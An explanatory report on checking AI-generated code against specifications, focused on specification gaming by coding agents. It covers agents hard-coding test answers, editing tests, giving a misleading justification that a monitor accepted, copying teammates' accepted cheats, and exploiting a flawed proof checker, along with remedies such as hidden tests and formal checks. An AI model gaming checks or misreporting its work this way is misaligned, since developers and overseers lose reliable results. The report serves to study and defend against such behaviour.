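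A user who read "keep one copy of each number" would notice the mistake, but this requires a literal translation that the user actually reads. Evidence from machine translation is mixed. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites a study of 52 users in which translating a text back into its original language (back-translation) raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. It also cites a study in which back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction.

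A model can also judge a specification directly, and may do it better than the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications it had written. It accepted 92% of the 336 that had passed a set of tests, but also 26% of the 191 that had failed, so its approval isn't enough on its own. If 80% of specifications were correct, these rates would make about 93% of the ones the model approved correct, compared with 85% of the ones the programmers approved. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different specifications and the model also saw a few sample tests.

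Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *FCP* (2026) reports correlated errors among models that write formal specifications, label examples and write code. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge also tended to err on the same cases.

The models that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes copied errors from the code. A checker that sees only the request can't do this.

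In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), such separation sharply reduced agreement between specification and program. One model turned the entry rules of clinical trials, such as age limits, into a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program that had to satisfy it. When both worked from the same list of facts already extracted from the text, the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each model read the original text separately, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 59% of the documents, and a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on 34%.

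Some of the disagreement was built in, because Maji told one model to translate the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant. Agreement doesn't prove that either reading is right, because both models can make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to ask a doctor about. But when the models do disagree, the disagreement shows where to ask a person, and the question can be as concrete as TiCoder's. If one model reads "over 18" as excluding 18-year-olds and the other includes them, a doctor who doesn't know Dafny can say whether an 18-year-old may join the trial.

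## Whether agents meet the wording of a specification and miss its purpose

A specification can be right, and everyone may agree on how to read it, and an agent can still satisfy it without doing the work it describes. This is specification gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking when an agent chases a score. Suppose the shop's programmer wants a function that lists the customers who ordered exactly once, and gives the agent three tests:

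| Orders came from customers | The list should be |
|---|---|
| 17, 17, 23, 40 | 23, 40 |
| 5, 5 | empty |
| 8 | 8 |

The agent could write code that counts each customer's orders. It could instead store the three expected lists, return the one that matches the input, and return an empty list for anything else. Both programs pass. If next month's orders come from customers 3, 9 and 9, the second program returns an empty list, and customer 3 never gets a voucher.

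Programmers have long relied on tests this thin because a colleague who wanted to solve the problem would never write the second program, and because they could also read the code. When an agent writes the code, the developer may look only at the test results. The agent also works toward those results, running the tests and editing the code until they pass. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

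### Visible tests and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can mislead a developer on long tasks. They had agents build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, most of which covered one feature at a time. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined these features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a withheld test might require all three in one query. The specification required such combinations to work, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

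Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose between drafts. Weaker models had larger gaps because they passed about as many visible tests as stronger models but fewer held-out tests.

Longer programs had larger gaps too. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

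In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

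Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the difference in pass rates the "reward hacking gap", but they accept that this agent wasn't cheating on purpose. The gap is therefore a better measure of how much visible test results overstate a program's correctness than of how often agents deliberately exploit the tests.

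A gap can appear even when people supervise the work. Under human guidance, Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, that passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On the SpecBench tests, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible set and 83.3% of the held-out set. Nearly all its failures were on faulty programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

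### Tests that contradict the instructions

A low score on held-out tests can mean that an agent gamed the visible tests or that it wasn't capable of building the program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated these explanations in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from two established coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the code has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions.

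On 349 tasks from real software projects, each with one altered value, the 2025 models passed this often:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the impossible versions of shorter, single-file problems, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Most agents either edited the tests or added special handling for the tested cases to the program.

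Some of the conduct that ImpossibleBench counts as cheating breaks a rule but deceives no one. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the test and openly report the repair. Other cases were harder to excuse. In one, Opus 4.1 was told to stop a program from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. The agent gave it precedence and called this backward compatibility, and an AI monitor accepted the explanation. On these larger tasks, monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cases of cheating.

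### Later models

Gaming continued after the 2025 models. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of tasks built in the same way. This figure comes from a separate experiment, so the five-point difference from GPT-5's rate means little. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model tested by the evaluation organisation METR. The cheating also made Sol's abilities hard to measure. Depending on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated, it estimated that Sol could handle tasks that take a person either 11 hours or more than 270 hours.

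CheatBench tested newer models on tasks that looked possible and came with an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing someone else's answer. Its ten categories include software, mathematics, writing and board games. Average scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix in a project's history, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never cheated, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68% of tasks. But GPT-6 Sol cheated on every writing task, so the absence of cheating in one category is weak evidence that a model won't cheat in another.

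Some agents evidently knew what they weren't supposed to do. When Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to demonstrate its ability to a manager, it wrote that using a colleague's designs would misrepresent its skills, then opened the colleague's file in its next action.

The UK's AI Security Institute concluded from its tests that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That would help explain why models of similar ability differ so much in their cheating.

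All these tests tempt the agent, so their rates are far higher than a developer should expect on ordinary work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives a better idea of the ordinary rate because it examines tasks that models had passed on standard benchmarks. In most of the comparisons, between 0% and about 4% of the passes were unearned. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues, where 12 of 49 passes were unearned.

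### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so one agent can copy another's shortcut. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using problems from ImpossibleBench that each had one faulty test. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing special cases for them, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as written. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

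When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. The system marked code in this record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the teammate's influence, because the team agents had also read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid planted cheats in the record, and Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% with no planted cheats to 96% with one. This comparison is probably fairer, and the effect is still large. The effect of the sentence alone also matters, because many developers tell their agents much the same thing.

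Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated as well. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission, but that any cheat in the record, even a rejected one, also shows agents how to cheat. Cheating was unusually attractive in this set-up because no honest program could pass, whereas an agent on an ordinary task would still have an honest way to succeed.

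The habit partly carried over to new problems. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat, when 20% of agents still cheated, than afterwards, when 82% did.

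None of this is inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in every one.

### Making a check harder to game

Hiding tests from an agent keeps it from hard-coding the answers. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored honest performance, but stopped only the cheats that relied on editing the tests. Vaid recommends that a team's system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

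Hidden tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and nobody had thought to give the supervised compiler invalid programs. They also become less useful if a developer passes each failure back to the agent and asks it to try again, because they soon guide the work just as visible tests do. Making the harder tests visible from the start had mixed results in SpecBench. It cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, although that task had only 11 held-out tests, and widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

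If a specification states a property that must hold for every input, the agent has no short list of answers to store. For the voucher function, a tool could generate 1,000 random lists of orders and check that the result contains every customer who appears exactly once and nobody else. The program with three stored answers would fail almost immediately. But somebody has to find a property that captures the purpose, which is easy for a list of customers and much harder for an app that should be pleasant to use. Random inputs can also miss a fault that only a rare input triggers.

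A proof removes that last weakness, but a wrong program can still satisfy an incomplete specification. If the specification required only that every customer on the list had ordered exactly once, a program that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet it, and the shop would send no vouchers.

Proof can also be used to check the tests themselves before an agent can game them. In SpecGuard, one AI agent turns the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another formalizes the tests. The proof system Lean then checks whether the two conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of the tasks with altered tests and wrongly cleared 8.1%, while an AI judge wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard reached no verdict on about a third of the tasks, and it raised a false alarm on 6% of the unaltered tasks.

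These proofs depend on accurate translations. Biyani and Dvijotham had an expert audit 60 translations, and 52 represented the task faithfully. One of the other eight reached the right verdict without comparing the specification with what the test required. The proof checker must also be reliable. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in a simplified proof checker, false proofs of all the remaining problems spread through the group in 27 minutes. Other agents, unprompted by people, audited the proofs and complained.

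The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what the work is for and what to do if the check is wrong. On a set of short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests. Under the stricter wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The stricter wording also helped much less on larger projects, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. On those projects, adding a formal way to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but did little for Opus 4.1.

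Newer models vary just as much. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, the average score fell from 47% to 4% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46% to 16% for Claude Fable 5.1, but rose from 75% to 80% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These sentences told agents how to behave but not why anybody wanted the program. Explaining the purpose might work better, though that is untested here. The shop's programmer could do it in one line: "We use this list every month to decide who gets a voucher." An agent that took this line seriously would have no reason to store three answers, because next month's orders will be different.
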